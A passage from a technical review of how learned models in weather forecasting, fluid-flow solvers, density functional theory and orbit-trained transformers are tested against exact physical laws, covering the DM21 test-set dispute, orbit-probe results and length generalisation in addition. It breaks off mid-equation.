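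The tests also cover few storms. Each training set produced 5,100 forecasts from each starting stage, but for only 20 storms, and the evidence for transfer into the North Atlantic comes from four. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) shows how to generate more storms. Hakim and Agrawal slightly adjusted the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model forecast a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. But an invented storm has no recorded outcome, so a tester would need an independent physical model to provide the reference answer.

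Even the recorded outcomes come from a reanalysis, ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Real Category 5 storms have an average pressure in ERA5 above the team's 970 hPa limit, so the 20 test storms leave out some real ones. According to the *Supporting Information* (2025) to the cyclone study, one of the 20 never existed and is an error of the physical model behind ERA5. These faults matter little when testing whether FourCastNet can extend the patterns in ERA5, because the training data share them, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know how strong a real hurricane will be.

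A simulator can supply many more events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. PlaSim takes little enough computing that they could simulate 50,000 summers and count how often week-long heatwaves of each intensity occurred. The emulator's own estimates were wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, which its training data would have contained, so extrapolation can't be the whole problem. For France, its estimate was correct for heatwaves expected about once in 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the true one there, so a test at that point alone would have missed the emulator's errors.

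## Learned parts inside equation solvers

Most of the weather and climate models above replace a whole simulation. A learned component can also compute a single quantity that is unknown or takes a lot of computation, inside a conventional equation solver that keeps the known physics. The network has to learn less than a physics-informed network, which has to represent the entire solution. Reference answers are also easier to find, because the solver's equations have exact consequences that hold far outside the training data.

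### Supersonic flow over a step

*Guarantees by Construction for Learned Finite Volume Schemes on Steady Supersonic Flow* (Gueyffier, 2026) puts a small network inside a solver for air moving faster than sound. The solver divides a channel into about 2,000 triangular cells and stores the average density, velocity and pressure in each. To calculate the flow between cells, it estimates values at their edges by extending each average along a slope estimated from the three neighbouring cells. Near a shock wave, where density and pressure jump, this can overshoot and produce a negative density or pressure, which stops the computation. The solver therefore multiplies the slope by a number between 0 and 1, called a limiter.

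Fixed formulas normally set the slope and the limiter. In this solver, a network with 1,404 parameters adjusts how much each neighbour counts towards the slope and chooses a limiter below a maximum that the solver computes. Any limiter below that maximum keeps the edge values within the range of the neighbouring averages. Additional fixed code keeps density and pressure positive, and neither went negative in any reported run of the full scheme. These protections don't depend on training, but they do depend on the rest of the solver. When Gueyffier replaced the solver's formula for the flow between cells with a common alternative, one cell failed after about 2,000 steps.

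The network trained on twelve cases at Mach 2 and Mach 3 (two and three times the speed of sound). Eight had a step rising from the channel floor, at height 0.15 or 0.25 and position 0.5 or 0.8. The other four had a bump, which rises like a step and then comes back down. The table compares the error with the network on and off.

| Test case | Relation to the training cases | Error, network off | Change with network on |
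|---|---|---|---|
| Step, height 0.15, position 0.5, Mach 2 (control) | One of them | 0.155 | +9% |
| Step, height 0.20, position 0.6, Mach 3 | Between training values | 0.575 | −38% |
| Bump, height 0.15, position 0.8, Mach 3 | Uses only training values | 0.534 | −29% |
| Step, height 0.15, position 0.5, Mach 4 | Faster than any | 0.288 | +90% |
| Step, height 0.15, position 0.5, Mach 5 | Faster than any | – | +81% |

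Neither improvement required extrapolation, although Gueyffier describes them as success on an unseen geometry and an unseen topology. The new step's height and position both lie between training values. The bump is even less novel, because the training set includes bumps with the same height, position, length and Mach number, though perhaps not in that combination. Only the Mach 4 and Mach 5 cases extrapolate, and the network nearly doubled the error in both. At Mach 4, this made the solver less accurate than it was with a standard limiter and no network, when its error was 0.443.

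The control case also got worse. Gueyffier's rule was that if learning doesn't improve the control, the training is at fault. Poor training probably doesn't explain everything, since the damage at Mach 4 was ten times as large. But both improvements were at Mach 3, and all three failures were on the same low step. Running that step at Mach 3 would show whether the speed or the step caused the failures.

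The paper's closing section makes the results harder to trust. It reports a reproducible gain on the control and at an unseen Mach number, which contradicts the table. It also lists two of the four kinds of test as undetermined, meaning that the direction of the effect changed between training runs, but doesn't identify which two.

### Using the shock formula

The equations of gas flow provide an exact reference for this problem. When a steady shock stands at right angles to the flow, conservation of mass, momentum and energy determines how much denser the air is behind it:

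ρ₂/ρ₁ = (γ + 1)M² / ((γ − 1)M² + 2).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities in front of and behind the shock, M is the Mach number of the incoming air, and γ is a property of the gas, equal to 1.4 for air. With that value, the formula simplifies to 6M²/(M² + 5), and the pressure ratio is (7M² − 1)/6.

| Mach number | Density ratio | Pressure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 10.3 |
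| 4 | 4.57 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 29.0 |

The density ratio rises slowly and never reaches 6, but the pressure jump is three times as large at Mach 5 as at Mach 3. The network's inputs are differences in density, velocity and pressure between neighbouring cells, so faster flow gives it much larger values than it was trained on, which probably explains much of the failure. Gueyffier found that the learned slopes alone raised the error at Mach 4 by 95%, while the learned limiter alone raised it by 3%. The built-in protections don't prevent such errors, because a slope can be badly wrong without making any density negative.

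Gueyffier measured error against a conventional solution on a finer mesh. That is a reasonable choice for a whole flow field, which has no simple formula, but the finer solution can share errors with the coarse one. The shock formula can reveal some of them. For this gas, a measure of entropy is ln p − 1.4 ln ρ, where p is pressure. It rises when air crosses a shock and then stays constant along the air's path until the next one. Air near the floor meets the shock ahead of the step at a right angle, so at Mach 3 its entropy should rise by

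ln 10.33 − 1.4 ln 3.86 = 0.45.

With the network off, the solver gave 0.45 just before the corner at the top of the step, which matches the expected value. Just after the corner it gave 0.76, although the air is expanding there and its entropy shouldn't change. Gueyffier calls this jump a known numerical error for this problem. If the finer-mesh solution contains a smaller version of the jump, a network scores better by reproducing part of the error.

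The density ratio alone would be a poor test of the network. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the solver conserves mass, momentum and energy regardless of the slopes the network outputs. In a straight channel, the air well in front of a steady shock and well behind it would therefore satisfy the formula even with a bad network. The slopes mainly affect how many cells the shock is spread over. The shock in the exact solution has no intermediate values, so a tester could also count the cells that have them.

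### Half an electron on each atom

In chemistry, a learned component can supply a term whose exact formula nobody knows. The energy of a molecule's electrons determines whether the molecule is stable and how it reacts, but the computation needed to find it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory works instead with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. A density functional is a rule that takes the whole density and returns an energy. Most of the contributions to this energy are known, except for the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the quantum effects that keep electrons apart and also cancels the false repulsion of each electron by itself. Chemists choose from hundreds of approximations to it.

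In 2021, DeepMind trained a neural network, DM21, to serve as the exchange-correlation functional. The solver starts with a guess at the electron density, uses the functional to find a density with lower energy, and repeats until the density stops changing. The functional therefore affects its own later inputs, so testing it on fixed densities can be misleading. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, measured this effect in their own functional. Its average error on its molecular training data was 3.20 kcal/mol with the fixed densities used in training and 4.48 kcal/mol with the densities it produced itself. Retraining on the new densities closed the gap. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kcal/mol.

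An exact condition gives a simple test of any functional. Suppose an atom has an electron half the time, so that it has half an electron on average. John Perdew and colleagues showed in 1982 that its energy must lie on a straight line between the energies for whole numbers of electrons:

E(N + δ) = (1 − δ)E(N) + δE(N + 1), for δ between 0 and 1.

A bare proton has energy 0 and a hydrogen atom has energy −0.5 hartree (1 hartree is about 627.5 kcal/mol), so a proton with half an electron must have energy −0.25 hartree. The hydrogen molecular ion, H₂⁺, has two protons and one electron. If the protons are far apart and the electron density divides evenly between them, each has half an electron, and the total energy must be −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5 hartree, the same as for a hydrogen atom with a bare proton far away.

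Common approximations fail this test because they aren't linear in the number of electrons. In a hydrogen atom, the electron's false repulsion of itself comes to 0.3125 hartree, and the exchange-correlation energy has to be −0.3125 to cancel it. The repulsion is proportional to the square of the charge, so for half an electron it falls to a quarter, or 0.078. But the simplest functionals make exchange proportional to the density to the power 4/3, and halving the density then leaves 40% of it. Even if such a functional were exactly right for the whole atom, it would give −0.124 for the half. The energy of each half would be

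−0.25 + 0.078 − 0.124 = −0.296,

and the total would be −0.592 instead of −0.5. That is an error of about 58 kcal/mol.

*The derivative discontinuity of the exchange-correlation functional* (2014) reported that existing functionals fail completely on H₂⁺ and H₂. A neural network doesn't solve this by itself. In *Grad DFT* (2023), a learned functional failed to extrapolate the energies of H₂⁺, H₂ and N₂ as their atoms moved apart, and it made H₂⁺ too strongly bound, as older functionals do.

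### The dispute over DM21's test set

DeepMind put the exact condition into DM21's training data. The data included 1,161 energies of molecules and reactions, and 1,074 energies of systems with a fractional charge or a fractional spin, such as a hydrogen atom with half an electron. DeepMind also trained a comparison version, DM21m, without the fractional systems. The main test was a bond-breaking benchmark, which pulled apart eleven two-atom molecules and ions, including H₂⁺, in stages. DM21 was much more accurate on this benchmark than DM21m and four widely used functionals. DM21m did slightly better than DM21 on two general chemistry benchmarks.

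In August 2022, Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues criticised this test in *Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”*, published in *Science*, where the DM21 paper had also appeared. They argued that about half of the bond-breaking benchmark implicitly overlapped with the training data. When the atoms of a stretched molecule are far enough apart, the molecule is nearly the same as two of the fractional atoms that DM21 trained on. Calculations for ions of hydrogen and helium showed the densities converging at intermediate distances. The benchmark's large flat regions, where pulling the atoms further apart hardly changes the energy, therefore resembled DM21's training data but not DM21m's. Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that DM21's score mainly showed memorisation.

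They also questioned the supporting tests. One test concerned how charge spreads over a pair of DNA bases, and they said nobody knows the correct answer. Another was a compressed chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, for which DM21 had given a solution with no magnetic pattern. The critics couldn't get DM21 to converge on this chain. With DM21m they found a similar solution, but also a magnetic one 44.4 kcal/mol lower in energy, so DM21's solution may not have been the lowest either.

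DM21's developers disputed the 50% estimate and the objections to the other tests in *Response to Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”* (2022), calling the criticisms either incorrect or irrelevant to their original paper's main conclusions.

The critics seem right about the overlap, whatever the exact percentage. DM21 adds up contributions from each point in space, so the energies of two distant pieces add. If it has learned −0.25 for one hydrogen atom with half an electron, it will give −0.5 for two of them far apart. The stretched H₂⁺ ion is therefore a useful check that training worked, but not a test outside the training data. A search for duplicate molecules would not have found this overlap, because the half-electron atom and the ion are different entries in any database.

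But the critics left open whether DM21 generalises, and some of the evidence they discuss suggests that it does. SIE4x4 is a small benchmark of four positively charged pairs, each stretched to several distances. Two of the pairs, H₂⁺ and He₂⁺, are also in the bond-breaking benchmark. The other two are a pair of ammonia molecules and a pair of water molecules, while the fractional systems in training were atoms. DM21 still beat DM21m on all four pairs, but its errors grew with distance, and another functional published in 2021 did better.

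DeepMind's comparison with DM21m does show that the fractional examples improved the results on stretched molecules. The improvement is valuable to chemists even if the network memorised the examples, because older functionals got those molecules badly wrong. *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022), a commentary by other researchers, credited DM21 with meeting a long-standing challenge on H₂, H₂⁺ and N₂. Gerasimov and colleagues also support teaching exact conditions through training data. They point out that adding another exactly understood system, a uniform gas of electrons, to DM21m's training data improved its results on all three groups of tests.

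A fairer test would remove every fractional example of some elements, retrain both versions, and then stretch molecules made of those elements. Li and colleagues used this approach for crystals. If DM21 still beat DM21m, it would have learned something about fractional electrons in general.

Accurate energies also don't guarantee that a functional works well in practice. Chemists use functionals to find a molecule's shape by moving its atoms until the energy stops falling, which requires a smooth energy surface. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2025), two of whom had signed the 2022 criticism, studied how DM21's lack of smoothness affects this task in *On the practical applicability of DM21 neural-network DFT functional for chemical calculations*. An earlier version, *On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations* (2025), found that DM21 took longer to calculate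 a single energy than a standard high-accuracy method, although functionals are supposed to be much faster.

### Exact conditions in newer functionals

Developers can build an exact condition into a functional, teach it through examples, or save it for testing. Testing a condition that the design guarantees can only reveal coding errors. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, Microsoft's learned functional. Its developers built in a few conditions, including a lower bound on the exchange-correlation energy and the rule that the energies of distant pieces add. The network learned the rest from about 400,000 energy differences.

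Luise and colleagues left out the condition that electron correlation must increase kinetic energy, which holds because electrons move faster to avoid one another. When trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, Skala largely violated this condition. With the full training set, it satisfied the condition for the atoms they checked, and its values were fairly close to independent references for hydrogen, helium, neon and argon. This is better evidence of learning than DM21's results on stretched ions because Skala was not trained on the quantity being tested, but it is still limited because the full training set included other properties of atoms. Luise and colleagues also explain that the condition strictly applies to a slightly different form of the theory from the one Skala uses.

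Skala does less well on stretched pairs. Its overall error on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 chemistry benchmarks, is 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best conventional functional in the comparison, and it ranks first on 32 of the 55. But on SIE4x4, one of those benchmarks, its average error is 12.68 kcal/mol. Three of the four hybrid functionals, which need more computation because they compute part of the exchange energy from the electrons' orbitals, have errors between 8.67 and 11.48 on SIE4x4. This weakness doesn't show in the overall score, just as FourCastNet's failure on strong hurricanes didn't show in global weather scores.

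Luise and colleagues also took more care to avoid overlap between training and test data. They removed any training molecule that had the same atoms and bonds as a molecule in either of their two main test sets. The rule exempts systems of one or two atoms, so it doesn't cover H₂⁺ or He₂⁺. It also compares only structures, so it would have missed the overlap between DM21's fractional atoms and its stretched molecules. Finding that kind of overlap requires checking which training examples already determine the test answer.

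Researchers disagree about how many exact conditions to build into learned functionals. *Exact constraints and appropriate norms in machine learned exchange-correlation functionals* (2022) pointed to growing evidence that these conditions help learned functionals work on new systems. Abdallah and colleagues criticise Skala for "abandoning exact constraints", which is an overstatement because Skala does build in some. Their objection to its use of atomic positions is better founded, because the exact functional depends only on the electron density. Their own functional, CIDER26SS, builds in rules for how the energy changes when the density is compressed or expanded, and is trained to fit the uniform electron gas almost exactly.

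The team tested CIDER26SS, a learned functional, on a well-known problem in surface chemistry. In experiments, a carbon monoxide molecule on platinum sits directly above one atom, but standard functionals place it in a hollow between atoms. CIDER26SS predicted the right position even after the team removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set. There are only a few possible positions, so a correct prediction could easily be luck, but the predicted binding energy and spacing of the platinum atoms were also close to experiment. However, the training set still included other transition metals, some of which behave like platinum.

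Exact conditions are useful tests even when a design is supposed to guarantee them, because the code may not implement the design correctly. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, had language models write small neural networks that predict how rubber and soft tissue respond to stretching. They checked each network against nine physical conditions over a broad sample of deformations. One condition is that rotating a piece of material must not change its stored energy. All nine held for 90% of the networks written by Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% of those written by Kimi K2.5. When a second copy of the language model inspected each design before its release, the shares rose to 95% and 60%.

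## A transformer trained on simulated orbits

Chemists have to test learned functionals without knowing the exact one. In a simulation, the experimenter can choose the law, called a planted law, and therefore knows it completely. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, determines both a planet's path and the force on it at every moment, so a tester can train a network on the paths alone and then check whether it can work out the forces.

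In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets accurately without knowing what force moved them. He described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a single sun, the two descriptions give the same positions, so predicting the path correctly doesn't require knowing the force.

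### Training on positions, testing on forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, each with at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, orbiting a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The team ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. The training set had 10 million sequences, each listing the coordinates of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The team divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the coordinates into tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer reads. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

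The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Planets move little between observations, so even assuming that each planet stays where it is would give an R² of about 0.998, judging from the team's reported errors. But the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that assumption, so it had learned to predict orbits.

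The team next fine-tuned the transformer, which means training a finished model further on a new task, to output the force on each planet of our solar system. The training data gave the correct force at 1% of the points, scaled so that each planet's largest force had length 1. At the other points, the correct answer is an arrow towards the sun whose length falls with the square of the distance, and the transformer predicted these arrows poorly. As a control, the team built an oracle, a simple method that is given the true masses, positions and velocities and copies from the two most similar labelled points. The oracle predicted the forces well, so 1% of the answers was enough for a method with this information.

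To find out what law the transformer was following, if any, the team fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 more solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to relate the transformer's predictions to the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

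| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion seems too strong, because the five samples were random draws from one test set and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas also look like failures to find any law. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, it never exceeds 0.001, and the formula for Galaxy 2 always gives 0.5403. In Galaxies 3 and 4, the terms 0.48/m₁ and 1/m₁ range from hundreds to millions, so the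 result jumps almost at random from one planet to the next.

The oracle also had an unfair advantage in this part of the test because it was given the masses. A heavier planet feels a stronger force but is harder to move by the same factor, so you can tell almost nothing about its mass from its path. Without the mass, you can't calculate the strength of the force from the positions. The team partly made up for this by putting two correct values from each test system into the training data.

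However, this can't explain the wrong arrows in our solar system, because scaling the forces removes the masses. The team also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits around each other do reveal their masses. The search then found m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

A smaller experiment tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the pattern is not hard to find with a calculator. The published example prompt shows two of the forces, and multiplying either by the squared distance gives about 0.0212. The experiment covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about newer models.

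### The inductive bias probe

A network could fail on force for some reason specific to that quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some answers over others when the data leave several possible. The probe uses only the network's answers after fine-tuning on very little data. Despite its name, it does not read the network's internal activations.

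The simplest version uses a lattice, a row of numbered positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each move goes right (R), goes left (L) or stays put. The current position is the state, meaning everything about the past that matters for what can happen next. The tester randomly assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each position, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and asks for the labels of others. After repeating this with 100 different labellings, the tester calculates

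R-IB = P(same answer | same state),

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

The first measures whether the network respects the state, and the second whether it distinguishes one state from another. The team rescales both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, and RR and RRLR both end at position 3. A learner that uses the position always gives the same answer to both sequences in a pair. Its answers to sequences from different pairs match half the time, because two positions get the same random label half the time. The table compares this learner with three worse ones. The last one counts moves to the right, ignores moves to the left, and gives unrelated answers to sequences with different counts, so it gives RLR and RR the same answer.

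| Learner | Same answer, same state | Same answer, different states | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Counts moves to the right | 50% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.75 |

Two of the useless learners get a perfect score on one measure, so neither measure means much alone.

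Orbits need a different version, because their states vary continuously. The team made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple linear function of the masses, positions and velocities. They fine-tuned the transformer on each and compared its answers for pairs of inputs x and x′ using

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer and the average is over the datasets. They did the same for an oracle fitted to the true state. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its values of I would match the oracle's. They were far off. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

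### Lattice and Othello results

The team also tested networks on the lattice and on Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8 by 8 board and flip each other's tiles. The pretraining data contained only lists of moves. After pretraining, the networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on a lattice with five positions and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives probe scores for three of the five designs. The LSTM and Mamba-2 process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, which suits tasks like tracking a position.

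| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

Scores were higher on lattices with fewer positions. In Othello, pretraining on 20 million games barely changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, so by these measures the transformer learned nothing useful about the board.

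The network may have learned to group boards by their legal moves, since it only had to predict moves and many different boards allow the same ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. A Mamba network fine-tuned to draw the board often drew the wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

However, the team's follow-up suggests that the probe misses some of what the transformer learned. They fine-tuned the networks to report which player had more tiles, which depends only on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Pretraining must therefore have taught it a good deal about the board, even though the probe scores showed no gain.

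Studies of internal activations support the same conclusion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined an earlier Othello transformer with a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's activations fitted to predict a known quantity. The readout correctly identified a square's contents 98.6% of the time when the choices were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", but only 74.5% when they were "black", "white" and "empty". The activations therefore contain almost all of the board. This is compatible with the results of Vafa and colleagues, who instead tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new from 100 examples.

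### Changing the training to get Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the orbit transformer failed because of choices in its design. They started with the 7,000 bins, each of which the network represents by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers are random at first, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. In the original trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn.

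Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because a network needs distances to calculate gravity. But the same network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have recovered distances somehow in its later layers. The poor map may have made Newton's law harder to learn, but it doesn't show that the network lacked information about distance.

Liu and colleagues found that fewer bins gave a much better map, and that using the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead avoided the problem. Training then minimises the squared distance between the predicted and true positions rather than treating each bin as a separate category. Vafa's team had tried using coordinates and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up when the network runs on its own output, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the input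 positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the best noise level, the network using coordinates predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, for every amount of training data they tried.

Even then, Newton's law appeared only after the researchers also shortened the context, the number of past positions the network can see. They used linear readouts to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

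| Context length | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

At lengths in between, the network changed gradually from one kind to the other.

The reason is fairly simple. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun with GM = 1, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass, and Δt is 0.2, as in Liu's data. The planet's previous position was (0.9801, −0.1987) and its current position is (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration points towards the sun and has size 1, so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network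 given only the two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass is proportional to the force, and can do the rest by simple addition.

With many positions, it can fit the ellipse instead. Any ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y,

where p sets the size and e₁ and e₂ describe the direction and amount of stretching. Three exact points are enough to find these three numbers, and more points help to average out errors. The force method is much more sensitive to errors. An error of 0.01 in each coordinate produces an error of about 0.022 in the straight-line step, more than half the size of the force term. This fits the finding that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions. A developer who chose the context length by accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the network that fits ellipses.

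Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the original problem by using one time interval instead of two. They also say that a linear readout shows only implicit knowledge, since the network never outputs Newton's equation and the researcher has to know what to look for.

A more important simplification is that every sun in their orbit data has the same mass, so the force depends only on where the planet is. In Vafa's data, the stars' masses vary, and two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly a star pulls. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would need a context of at least three positions to predict the next one there. The designers also chose a context of two because they knew that the current and previous positions are enough to predict the next one under Newton's law, so the success partly reflects their knowledge, as with the redesigned networks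 for shortest paths.

### Damage from fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the test itself in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, a second reply from February. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear readout to the transformer before any fine-tuning. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the readout's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A readout of the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the accuracy. After full fine-tuning on forces, the correlation was 0.05, because fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

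Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That could explain the bad arrows in our solar system, which has only one star. But it can't easily explain the strange formulas, which Vafa's team got after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

The readout also matched Newton's law poorly, with an average error of 24.5%. The formula the team extracted from it had a 1/r² term plus an extra term involving the distance and the star's mass. The best interpretation is probably that the pretrained network contained a rough version of the force and that fine-tuning did not use it. This is still a problem for anyone who hopes that a model trained on positions will adapt easily to other physics questions.

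### Accurate prediction and the underlying law

Neither reply refutes Vafa's main point that accurate prediction doesn't establish that a network has learned the law behind the data. Liu's results support it, since of the two kinds of network, the one with more accurate predictions represented the force less precisely. In another example, from *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), the energy of the generated trajectories varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as that of the true ones, although networks of this kind can be fairly accurate over short periods. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy should hardly vary, but testing against an exact conservation law reveals an error that may not show up in a position score.

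The opposite inference, that one failure shows a limit of the architecture, is no safer. Liu's team got a transformer to represent force accurately by changing its inputs, training and context. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which tested video-generating models, likewise warns that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law". A model can represent a law and still produce a wrong result for another reason.

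Tests in which the two explanations predict different paths would settle more than further arguments about readouts. For example, a tester could give a planet a sudden push halfway through a sequence, after which Newton's law gives its new path exactly. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should predict correctly again once both positions come after the push, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using points from the old orbit.

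*Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) trains networks only on attractive gravity, then changes the law and has them predict motion under repulsive gravity. The score is 1 if the predicted path follows the new law and 0 if it follows the old one. In one design, the strength of gravity multiplies the learned force, so a negative strength reverses the force. A pass by that design shows that the network learned a usable force from attractive orbits, but the designer supplied the rule for reversing it.

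## Sums and puzzles longer than the training examples

Long addition follows the same procedure whatever the length of the numbers, so someone who can add three-digit numbers can also add three-hundred-digit numbers, given enough time. A computer can supply the exact answer at any length. Researchers therefore use addition to test whether a network trained on short numbers has learned the procedure. They call success on inputs longer than the training examples "length generalisation".

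*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The networks train on binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and then have to add numbers with 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts only if every digit is right and the network stops in the right place, so 1011 + 0110 must give 10001 followed by an end marker. By this standard, a network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time would solve only about half of the 60-digit sums.

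### Positions and carries

A transformer has to work out from position which digits to add. In 123 + 456, the 3 and the 6 are four places apart, and in general the units digits of two n-digit numbers are n + 1 places apart. A network trained on numbers of up to 19 digits has never had to match digits more than 20 places apart, so it may fail on longer numbers even if it handles every column correctly. Index hints help by putting the same label next to digits in the same column, and some position encodings help by giving those digits the same position number.

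The order in which the network writes the answer's digits also matters. The sum 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the input. A network that writes the units digit first needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one for each digit.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagics at Apple conjectured that a transformer tends to succeed on inputs longer than its training examples if a short program, made only of operations that transformers perform easily, solves the task at every length. Addition fits this description much better with reversed digits and index hints than in its usual form. Transformers may be unable to extend other tasks without writing out intermediate steps, because they apply the same number of layers however long the input is. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*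 (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) points out that recurrent networks can track a changing state over any length but transformers can't. An example of such a state is the position of a ball hidden under one of five cups during a long series of swaps.

According to the same paper's review of earlier work, these aids have helped transformers add numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but not perfect accuracy. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that much larger factors are still hard to reach reliably, even with careful tuning.

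Training on longer examples of a related task can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that a transformer trained only on addition with reversed digits failed on numbers longer than those it trained on. When it also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as adding each column without carrying, it could often add numbers as long as those in the related task. Similarly, the weather model forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms in another. This transfer between tasks makes large language models hard to test, because their training data may contain long examples of many related tasks.

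### A network that adds thousands of digits

Papazov and colleagues got much further with a different design and more informative training data. They trained an agent that moves over a grid of cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves at most one cell in any direction. The training data were recordings of a hand-written program doing sums this way, which included what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

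The agent's own memory is a short list of numbers h. If it reads symbol x, it updates its memory by

new h = A(x) h,

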